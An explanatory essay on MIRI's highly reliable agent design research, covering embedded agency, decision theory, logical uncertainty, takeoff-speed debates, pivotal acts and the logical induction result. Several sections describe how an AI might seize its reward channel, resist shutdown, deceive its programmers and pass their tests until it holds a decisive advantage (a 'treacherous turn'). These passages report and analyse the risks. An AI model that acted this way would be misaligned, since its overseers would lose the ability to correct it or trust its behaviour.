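# Highly Reliable Agent Designs and the Hope That the First AGI Would Be Built Transparently

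## What a highly reliable agent design is, and what MIRI bet on it

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is a branch of theoretical research on artificial intelligence that aims for a complete, principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. The account should be good enough that engineers could understand the thinking of a machine they built using it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, coined the name in 2014 and did most of the research.

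MIRI focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with at least the full range of human cognitive abilities. Its main concern is alignment, which means making such a system reliably pursue what its operators intend. Until about 2013, the institute put most of its effort into building a community of people concerned about the risks from AGI. It then turned to mathematics, and in 2017 shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. Today MIRI mostly publishes policy memos and warnings about superintelligence. The mathematical programme was always small, with three researchers in mid-2015.

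Its founding technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), splits alignment into three problems. The first, HRAD, is designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has. The second is making the agent tolerate its designers' mistakes, so that it doesn't resist correction or shutdown. The third is specifying goals worth pursuing. "Agent foundations" is the name for the whole agenda, and HRAD is the largest part because it offered the most questions that a mathematician could start on immediately. HRAD was never supposed to be sufficient, since a highly reliable agent with a bad goal would reliably pursue that goal.

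### What counts as understanding a system

The case for theory starts from a doubt about testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by mutation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead of using capacitors, as a human engineer would have, one of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI (2015) concluded that if the experimenters had tested their designs on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, no amount of testing would have warned them of this, because the simulation wouldn't have included radio reception.

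A system smarter than its designers would presumably find stranger solutions than that, with more at stake. So Soares and Fallenstein wanted designers to have a formal understanding of the system as well as test results. This meant knowing precisely what abstract problem the system is meant to solve, and precisely why the practical system can be expected to solve it. The second part has to wait until there is a practical system to study, but the first is a theoretical question that people can work on now.

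MIRI used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play it perfectly. The computer would list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on, until each branch of the tree ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It would then work backwards from the ends, choosing the best result for itself on each of its own turns and assuming the worst on each of its opponent's.

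No computer can finish that calculation, because the tree is far too big. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in the 1990s, used shortcuts instead. But a programmer who understands the full calculation knows what the shortcuts are meant to approximate, and can explain why one rule of thumb for scoring positions is better than another. A programmer who knew only what Poe knew would have to rely on trial and error. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

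MIRI conceded that application has often come before theory, and that poorly understood methods might well be enough to produce a superintelligent system. But it argued that theory ought to come first where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### The computer the size of Jupiter

To find the missing theory, MIRI asked what would still be unsolved if the task were far easier. In a thought experiment, it asked what program you would write if you had a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, and your only goal were to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The program wouldn't need to be efficient or account for the subtleties of human values.

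Nobody knew, and the reason has to do with the two best existing theories of ideal reasoning. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, describes a perfect predictor. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where its data come from. A program *n* bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the predictor discards the programs that got something wrong and predicts the next bit from a weighted average of the rest. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds action. In each turn AIXI acts and receives an observation and a reward. It uses every surviving program to predict the reward from each course of action, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. Neither theory can run on any real computer, however large, because both require exact answers about infinitely many programs, some of which never halt.

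MIRI admired this work, and counted reinforcement learning (learning to maximise a reward signal) as solved in principle because of it. But the work doesn't show how to build an agent that maximises diamonds. AIXI can use its hypotheses to predict what it will observe next, but it can't look inside them to count the carbon atoms in the worlds they describe. It can only maximise a reward that arrives through its senses, and for a sufficiently clever agent the surest way to do that is to seize the channel the reward comes through. AIXI is also defined as separate from its world, whereas a real machine is part of the world, so it can be damaged or copied, and other agents can predict it.

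That last failing comes up throughout the programme. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI as saying that HRAD problems come from trying to extend formal models of agents to the case where the agent is part of its environment and must reason about itself as it would about any other physical system. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 restatement of MIRI's agenda is titled "Embedded Agency" for this reason.

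### The four research topics

Realistic world-models is the topic closest to the diamond problem. Soares and Fallenstein asked what should replace Solomonoff's theory for a reasoner that is itself part of the world. Its hypotheses should be worlds that contain the reasoner, but nobody had specified which worlds those are or what would make one simpler than another. They also asked how an agent finds the things it cares about inside its own model. Suppose a machine's goal defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the machine then discovers quantum mechanics and its best model no longer has atoms among its basic parts. Its goal still refers to atoms, so it needs a way to connect the goal's terms to the new model, which AIXI lacks.

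Decision theory studies what makes an action the best one available. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each possible action and pick the best, but a deterministic program will take only one action, so the other branches describe something that cannot happen. This causes problems when two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. An agent using standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed, since nothing physical connects the two, and defects. Both copies therefore defect and do worse than if they had cooperated. An agent that took into account that both copies would make the same move would cooperate. It is less clear how far this reasoning extends, for example when the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming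 language or matches it only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein thought that causal reasoning was probably good enough to support a smarter-than-human system, and they worried that such a system could be very capable and still go wrong in a systematic way.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that follow from what you already know but that you lack the time or computing power to work out. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a very distant digit of pi should sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a coherent reasoner must give the right digit probability 1 and the others 0. The theory assumes that the reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Any real machine thinking about the effects of a plan, or about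 what a piece of software will do, has to guess at some of these things, as the person does with the digit. The existing proposals for assigning such probabilities were all flawed. One had attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer could even approximate it.

Soares came to see logical uncertainty and decision theory as nearly the whole of AI. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, a reply to experts whom a large grant-maker had asked to assess MIRI's papers, Soares (2016) imagined a function that takes an agent's next action and returns how good the universe turns out to be. Acting well means finding an action that makes the output large. Nobody can compute the function, so the agent needs a theory of logical uncertainty to estimate it. There is also a different candidate function for each way of reading "if the agent takes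 this action", so the agent needs a decision theory to pick the right one.

The fourth topic, Vingean reflection, is how to reason about agents smarter than oneself. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict such agents. Soares and Fallenstein expected that humans would build a moderately intelligent system which would then improve itself or build a successor, so the outcome would depend on how well the first system judged the second. The first system can't check what a smarter successor would do in every situation. It has to argue in general terms that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's is sound too because it reasons the same way. That argument fails in formal logic. Kurt Gödel proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that trusts only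 what it can prove cannot vouch for another agent using the same logic. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Soares later agreed with a reviewer that a well-designed probabilistic reasoner probably wouldn't have the same problem, since humans mostly manage to trust themselves. MIRI planned to find out how such a reasoner would work.

### Transparent boxes and black boxes

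The clearest explanation of why this might make an AI system more transparent came from Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, who distinguished top-level reasoning from subsystem reasoning. Top-level reasoning is what the system does in a way its designers understand, for instance by a well-studied algorithm. Subsystem reasoning is any reasoning the top level gives rise to that the designers, by default, do not understand as an algorithm.

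One example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its top level includes a tree search that explores lines of play, training through games against itself, and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Its programmers could explain all of these, but they could not explain in the same way what goes on inside the policy network, the neural network that proposes promising moves. That network might contain some sort of prediction of each move's consequences. Taylor didn't find this alarming in AlphaGo's case, because the top level accounted for most of the program's strength.

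An AI powerful enough to change the course of history would have to be good at choosing actions by their consequences across the whole range of real situations. If its designers have no theory of how to do that well, they can't write that ability into the top level of the system. MIRI worried that training might produce it anyway in a subsystem, along with a goal that nobody chose. HRAD was the attempt to find the core of good reasoning first and build AI around it. This assumes that a fairly simple core exists and that problems like decision theory are the right place to look for it. Taylor acknowledged that this choice of problems rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

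In an exchange with Taylor, Soares said he did not think designers had to understand good reasoning to build a very capable system, and that he would be less worried if they had to. He thought people who understood it would be better equipped to build systems in which the important reasoning happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes".

Soares explained that MIRI used logic because mathematics has no better tool for stating claims like "this program outputs 7". MIRI did not want to build an AGI out of theorem provers, and Soares said that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, described the intended route in an email that Soares published with the comments. The first step was to get enough conceptual clarity to see that a problem is open. The second was to find a solution that assumes unlimited computing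 power. A version that works with whatever machine learning techniques people are using by then would come much later.

MIRI's supporters gave different accounts of how the theory would lead to a safe machine. Rice and Manheim found these accounts vague and distinguished several of them. In one, the theory is good enough for people to build an agent from the ground up. In another, it is good enough for them to predict the behavior of any agent, including one that somebody else trained as a black box. Rice and Manheim compare the difference to that between "there exists" and "for all", since a builder needs only one safe design, while a predictor has to deal with whatever agent turns up. MIRI staff often made a looser argument, which they called deconfusion, that people who are less confused about reasoning will make fewer bad mistakes even if nobody ever finds an exact theory. The hope for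 a transparent first AGI is mainly part of the builder's account, which is seriously weakened if engineers build AGI by some other method. The deconfusion argument is weakened much less.

### Three claims in one bet

The hope rests on the claims that AI will be opaque by default, that opaque AI is very hard to align, and that basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

MIRI and its critics agreed about what would happen by default. One reviewer wrote that, judging by the recent history of AI, people were unlikely to develop a strongly principled understanding of the reasoning in practical systems. Soares replied that he saw no disagreement on that point. MIRI had already remarked in 2015 that researchers were advancing deep neural networks without theoretical foundations to explain why they worked so well. MIRI expected opaque systems to prevail unless somebody intervened, so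 their later success doesn't refute its forecast.

Soares guessed that much of the real disagreement was over the second claim. He was far more pessimistic than the reviewers about making a highly capable system safe when nobody has a principled understanding of its abstract reasoning. In 2016 there was little direct evidence either way, because no such system existed. Bird and Layzell's oscillator shows that a search process can satisfy its test in a way nobody foresaw. It doesn't show that people can never learn to catch such things in a trained system or train them away, and much of the argument since has been about whether they can.

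The third claim came up in an exchange in which a reviewer gave double Q-learning as an example of good research. Q-learning is a standard way for a system to learn how valuable its options are, but it tends to overestimate them. Double Q-learning corrects this bias, and it improved the deep learning systems of the day. Soares had nothing against such work, but thought the machine learning community would do it without MIRI's help. He suggested that the real dispute was over whether dedicated research could change how people do AI as much as the move from expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) to deep learning had, and whether such a change was necessary.

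That is a lot to expect from a handful of mathematicians. The precedents that MIRI cited were Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon on chess. They are good evidence that theorists can lay foundations well before engineers need them, but weaker evidence for the bet, because none of these people had to draw a field away from a method that was already working, and by 2015 deep learning was working very well. Soares himself listed two further disputes, over whether MIRI's particular approach could cause the shift even if MIRI carried it out well, and over how well MIRI was carrying it out. He attributed much of the disagreement to mathematical intuitions that he found very hard to put into words, and since argument had not settled it, he hoped that a track record of solved problems eventually would.

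The bet depended on both of the disputed claims. If opaque systems can be aligned by other means, a transparent design is useful but not necessary. If basic research can't change which kind of AI comes first, MIRI could be entirely right about the danger and HRAD would still not produce the transparent AGI MIRI hoped for. The bet also assumed that coming first matters. A transparent AGI that arrived second would be nearly as good, unless the first one was already so far ahead that nothing built afterwards could matter much.

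## The argument from a fast takeoff in one project

MIRI cared so much about the first AGI because it expected a fast local takeoff, in which one project's AI rises rapidly from modest to overwhelming capability while the others stay behind. Designing AI is itself intellectual work, so, the argument goes, an AI that is good at it could improve itself or build a better successor, which could then do the same. The gains would come quickly, and most of them would stay inside the project that started the process. Past some point the system would be too capable for anyone to stop or correct. Its designers therefore couldn't rely on trial and error to find their worst mistakes, and would have to understand the design before they switched it on.

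### Research that speeds itself up

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

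Good also thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design one, but Soares didn't assume this.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that the machine doesn't have to be as capable as Good's, because it only has to be good at building AI and could still be bad at, say, charming people. He guessed that the process would start somewhere in the very wide range between an improved optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and a sped-up copy of the mathematician John von Neumann that could work on many things at once.

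What happens next depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. If it leads to little, the process dies out, and millions of artificial von Neumanns accomplish only slightly more than one. If it leads to a moderate amount, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, and no single system accounts for much of the progress. If it leads to a lot, the first AI to reach the threshold far outpaces everything else.

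Yudkowsky expected large returns, partly because of human evolution. Evolving from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as evolving from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently didn't become drastically harder. Humans also never used their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers made people richer but didn't give them faster neurons, whereas an AI could buy more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms. Yudkowsky admitted that this account of evolution was very oversimplified, and it is indirect evidence at best, since what is easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers and vice versa.

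Computer chess is often cited as evidence against a fast takeoff, because exponential increases in computing power produce only linear gains in a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of one player beating another. Measured by those odds, the gains are exponential. So chess shows diminishing returns only if there is a reason to prefer Elo to the odds, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence in general.

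### What a growth equation can show

A common way to model the feedback is to let the speed of improvement depend on the current level of capability:

dI/dt = c·Iᵏ

Here *I* is the AI's capability, *t* is time, and *c* sets the pace. The exponent *k* measures the strength of the feedback, since doubling *I* multiplies the speed of improvement by 2ᵏ. Suppose *c* = 1 and capability starts at 1. For *k* = 0.5 the solution is *I* = (1 + *t*/2)², which is polynomial growth. For *k* = 1 it is *I* = eᵗ, which is exponential growth. For *k* = 2 it is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which approaches infinity as *t* approaches 1.

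| Time | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no solution |

Halfway to the explosion, the *k* = 2 system has only doubled, and it might be hard to tell from the other two with noisy measurements. Between *t* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.99 it grows tenfold. With any exponent above 1, the system becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*k* − 1), which is *t* = 10 for *k* = 1.1.

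Steady exponential growth requires *k* to be exactly 1, which makes it look like a fluke. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) made a similar argument in words. A process that feeds back on itself should either flatline or blow up, and a gradual rise on a human timescale would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. But Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that no mathematics could predict a takeoff's course quantitatively, because real progress is full of jumps and bottlenecks. A reader replied that Yudkowsky then had no grounds for calling the gradual outcome unlikely. The reader was right, at least about this argument, because it is hard to be confident about the curve's shape while refusing to predict the curve.

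The equation also leaves out most of the factors that would decide the matter. For example, it has no ceiling. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* observed that a program already running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. After that, further gains require better hardware, which takes longer.

It also treats *k* as given, when *k* is the net result of opposing forces. Ord discusses models, borrowed from the economics of innovation, in which AIs do the research and each improvement makes them more efficient at it. If the amount of computing hardware stays fixed, the exponent is 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra research labour helps, given that researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. The curve goes to infinity only if λ is larger than β, which is an empirical question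 that people can't settle by reflecting on feedback loops.

Ord's own contribution concerns the generation time, which is his term for the time it takes to go round the loop once. Real AIs improve in steps rather than continuously, because someone or something has to design and train each new one. If each generation adds the square of its capability, which is the step-by-step version of *k* = 2, then capability starting from 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but it reaches infinity in a finite time only if the length of each generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generations can get arbitrarily short.

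Knowing that capability won't become infinite isn't much comfort if it rises three-million-fold in five generations. The time people have to examine each system before the next one exists matters more for MIRI's argument. If a generation takes six months, they have that long, but the next system may be so much stronger that what they learned no longer applies. Ord warns that big jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of AIs of intermediate power.

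### Why one project might pull ahead

The equation has only one *I*, so it can't be used to tell whether one project wins or the whole world accelerates together. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, with many people inventing things that others then built on.

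Hanson opened by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse the public had seen. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson attributed this to most tools needing thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of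 builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list of what affects the size of a winner's lead, such as how much information leaks to competitors, but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson wasn't sure what the term meant, and didn't see why AIs would build on past wins any more than human teams with tools do.

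Engelbart's case shows that a head start on mutually improving tools isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because human engineers still did the thinking, and they stayed about as clever as before.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper notes that China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with the ancestors of humans, because the genes for better brains didn't cross from one species to the other. So one question is whether improvements to one AI will work in another. In 2013, AI projects were using such different designs that Yudkowsky thought they would have little to trade. He respected Hanson's argument that this might change, and conceded that sharing among open-source chess programs had sped up progress.

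Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a single winner was speed. If a simple trick produced superintelligence in five seconds, the runner-up would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. Suppose that, in the growth equation, a rival follows the leader's curve exactly but 0.09 units of time behind. With *k* = 1, the leader is always about 9% more capable. With *k* = 2, it is 1.9 times as capable at *t* = 0.9 and ten times as capable at *t* = 0.99. If growth is explosive, a small lead becomes a large one, so locality needs little independent support. With slower growth, the case for a single winner has to rest on secrecy, incompatible designs or unequal resources, and Hanson's objections matter much more.

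### Why there might be only one attempt

A very capable AI could resist its operators without disliking them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve if the AI is switched off. Soares and Fallenstein thought training would not reliably fix this. If programmers punished an agent for trying to seize control of its reward, they would only give it a reason to deceive and placate them, including by passing their tests, until it had a decisive advantage.

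Soares compared the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can send software updates to a probe only if its antenna, its receiver, and the code that installs updates all work, and they can't fix those parts from the ground. Likewise, the parts of a smarter-than-human AI that let people correct the rest must be right on the first real use. Yudkowsky concluded that people probably get only one chance to build something smarter than themselves that cares about what they care about.

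Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor illustrates the case for having the theory in advance. In late 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that it would start a self-sustaining reaction between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. The team put in neutron-absorbing rods before building that high, then pulled one out a little at a time. When the reaction sustained itself, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to sustain the reaction by the same margin, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

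Fermi could approach the threshold gradually because he knew where it was and what governed it. Someone who simply kept adding bricks to see what happened would have seen unremarkable measurements until very late. The example shows how a record of safe tests can mislead people who lack a theory of what they are testing, though it doesn't prove that AI behaves like uranium, and Yudkowsky didn't offer it as proof.

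MIRI didn't think people had to work out everything beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein assumed that early systems would contain mistakes, and they were willing to leave much of the later research to early smarter-than-human systems, if people could trust them. People first needed enough theory to know exactly what task they were handing over. But Yudkowsky expected a careful project to keep its AI from certain kinds of self-improvement until the AI could show that they were safe, which would be a significant handicap against less scrupulous competitors. A fast takeoff makes the first design more important, but it also makes it harder for a careful team to finish first.

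### Taylor's five steps

Jessica Taylor's write-up of the motivations for HRAD, which MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced, reaches a similar conclusion without a growth curve. It uses the idea of a pivotal act, meaning something that decisively changes the course of history, such as stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The argument goes:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at choosing actions by their consequences.
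2. By default, AI development won't put that kind of reasoning at the top level, where designers understand it.
3. So the first such systems will do it in subsystems that their designers don't understand.
4. Reasoning of this kind in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
5. So by default the first AIs capable of pivotal acts will have the wrong goals, and will cause a catastrophe.

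The claim about random goals is the least obvious. Soares usually illustrated it with evolution, which selected humans strictly for passing on their genes but produced creatures that love good food, justice and each other, and use birth control. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor led to the write-up, at first thought that selection would push a subsystem towards a reasonable goal. Taylor replied that agents with very different final goals would behave alike during selection, since they would all find the same intermediate goals useful, so selection would do little to favour reasonable final goals over others. Taylor still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that the goals would turn out right if an agent's survival depended directly on doing the task well.

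Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the opening premise, because the first AI to perform a pivotal act might be as narrow as AlphaGo, which reasons about the consequences of moves in Go but not about consequences in the physical world. Another reader doubted that this would help. People and limited AIs might perform the act together, and much the same worry would apply if nobody could follow the reasoning of the whole arrangement.

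### What depends on speed, and what on a single winner

Much of this survives if takeoff is slow or spread across many projects, but MIRI's strategy survives less well than its diagnosis.

| Claim | Needs a fast takeoff? | Needs one dominant project? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers won't understand the important reasoning by default | No | No |
| That reasoning comes with unintended goals | No | No |
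| One AI can perform a pivotal act | No, but speed helps | Mostly |
| Unintended goals lead to catastrophe | No, but speed helps | No, but it makes the route simpler |
| People can't learn from weaker systems first | Yes, unless the worst failures appear only in strong ones | No |
| The first AGI's design settles the outcome | Only as a way of producing a large lead | Yes |

Taylor acknowledged that pivotal acts mostly make sense in a local takeoff. With many AIs of similar strength, the worry is that those with the wrong goals will find ways to cooperate that harm humans. Cotton-Barratt thought such a world would be uncomfortable but would not necessarily end in catastrophe.

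Yudkowsky argued that if one project takes control of the future, its AI has to be good enough, and being nearly right may be worth nothing, just as dialling nine-tenths of a phone number doesn't connect you to nine-tenths of the person. If a million AIs share the future and one of them has good goals, he thought, humans might still get a millionth of the universe, which would be a large amount. Even then, somebody would have to solve the technical problem before the AIs as a group outpaced humans.

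### Would the failures come early?

Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, disputed the claim that nobody can learn from weaker systems. Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, and put HRAD's chance of being very helpful at around 10%. He agreed that for some advanced AIs there would be a point after which people couldn't intervene. But he thought that if ignorance of the theory does expose AI systems to many unforeseen problems, some informative failures would probably appear before the systems became extremely powerful. Researchers who were looking for such failures could then recognise the need for more theory and develop it.

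Dewey didn't think this was guaranteed. Early failures might be too rare, or come too late, or have no clear connection to the missing theory. Some failures wouldn't appear in weaker systems at all. The main example is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win.

The treacherous turn is a serious objection, but it is much stronger if takeoff is fast. An AI that is going to deceive people competently will presumably be bad at it first, and a clumsy attempt would be a very informative failure. Somebody will probably notice if AIs spend years at that stage, but there won't be any early failures to notice if they pass through it in a week or don't attempt deception until they are good at it.

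People who disagree about the speed of takeoff therefore also disagree about how much warning there will be. In the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that takeoff would be gradual, with world output doubling over four years before it ever doubled in one. He reasoned that before anyone built an incredibly powerful AI, people would have built slightly worse ones that were already valuable enough to transform the economy. AI's effect on the world would then be obvious well before AI could destroy it, and people would have time to experiment with approaches to safety.

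*Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of notes that answers the essay point by point, accepts that the change would be obvious but doubts that there would therefore be time to experiment. AI capabilities could rise gradually at first and then suddenly. Experiments on earlier systems help only if later systems resemble them, so a slow start is good news mainly for people who expect AGI to come from existing methods.

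Dewey had summarised MIRI as believing that even minor mistakes in an advanced AI's design would probably cause catastrophic misalignment. Soares replied that he expected any large piece of software to contain plenty of trivial flaws, and that an AGI's code didn't have to be free of bugs or proven safe to be worth running. He thought even a serious flaw would most likely mean that the system didn't work, and that another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it.

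Soares worried about mistakes that look small early in the design but make the finished system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special zero character instead of storing the text's length. A program that misses the marker, or copies text into too small a space, can run on into memory that holds something else, and attackers have exploited such errors. The choice must have seemed trivial at the time, but it was still a major source of security holes decades later.

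This argument is more modest than the one about a single uncorrectable attempt, and it holds up better. Soares expected a safety-conscious team either to fail to build AGI or to see plainly that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in any reasonable amount of time. Early warnings don't solve the second problem, because the team already knows its system is misaligned but lacks the time and a design it can repair. Similarly, programmers have known for decades what is wrong with C's strings, and they are still fixing the consequences. The speed of takeoff still matters, because the time a team has depends partly on how close its competitors are, but the argument doesn't require an AI to become superintelligent in seconds.

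## What the logical induction theorem proves

A team can understand a design in advance only if somebody has worked out what good reasoning is. MIRI came closest to doing that for logical uncertainty, in *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues. They proved that a computer program can assign sensible probabilities to every statement of arithmetic, including statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or refute. The probabilities are sensible in the sense that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount.

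### Why ordinary probability fails

Probability theory can't represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't yet calculated a distant digit of pi. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. A true statement of mathematics follows from any other, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and you have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, recognised the problem in 1950. Several people have proposed suspending the rule until somebody proves the implication, but that leaves open what the probability should be in the meantime.

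A program can easily get the right answers eventually. It could give every statement probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and change a statement's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, it would give probability 1 to every theorem and to nothing else. But it would be useless, because its probability for a statement would carry no information until it found a proof.

### Two partial answers

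By the spring of 2016 MIRI had two results that each solved part of the problem. One of them, *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), dealt with logical relations between statements. For example, if a program outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever on each input *n*, it can't output both 0 and 1, so the probabilities of those two outcomes should add up to at most 1, even before anyone has time to run the program. The paper's main condition concerns three lists of statements that a computer can write out quickly, with the time needed for the *n*th statement growing no faster than some fixed power of *n*. If exactly one of the three *n*th statements is provably true for every *n*, the sum of their probabilities must tend to 1. The paper meets this condition by modifying an algorithm of Demski's, which approximates the result of running random programs, reading their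 output as claims about which statements are true, and keeping the claims that don't contradict earlier ones.

The other result was about statistical patterns. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) had proposed a simple test, in which a forecaster must estimate the probability that each of a series of enormous numbers begins with a 1. Nobody can calculate the numbers, but Benford's law, a rule about leading digits, suggests an answer of about 30%. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied the more general task of predicting large computations by watching how smaller ones turn out. The answers may arrive arbitrarily late, so a forecaster might make a million related guesses, all wrong in the same way, before learning that the first was wrong. They showed that no method can converge on the right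 predictions in every such case. But in their main setting, their method converged on the best possible predictions by scoring forecasters only on widely spaced predictions that were independent of each other. Their bounds on how long this takes were very weak.

Neither result guaranteed what the other did. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and outputs 0 about 60% of the time with no discernible pattern. Inductive coherence requires the probabilities of the three outputs to add up to 1, but it would allow a probability of one third for each, or certainty that the output is 2. A statistical learner would find the 60% frequency, but it treats each list of statements separately. The same statement can appear, differently worded, in one list where 60% of the statements are true and in another where 20% are. Going by these frequencies would give the statement two different probabilities,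 when logic allows only one.

The methods were also hard to combine. A statistical learner typically averages many experts' forecasts, giving more weight to experts that have been accurate. But "exactly one of these three statements is true" isn't a forecast about any of the three, so an expert that knows only this can't submit one. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the forecasters with traders. If shares in the three statements cost 80 cents in total, and each share pays a dollar if its statement is true, a trader can buy one of each and be sure of getting a dollar back without knowing which statement is true.

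### The market and the criterion

The construction starts with a deductive process, a growing list of proved statements. For example, the list on day *n* could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters. Each day, every sentence in the language also has a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 amounts to a probability of 75%.

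A trader is a program that issues a set of buy and sell orders each day. It is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders for day *n* grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The orders can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with those prices, so a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly.

Continuity matters because some sentences are about the market itself. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". This sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. If traders switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price is stable. If a trader's orders instead change continuously with the price, and it buys at one price and sells at another, then at some price in between it does neither, and that price is stable.

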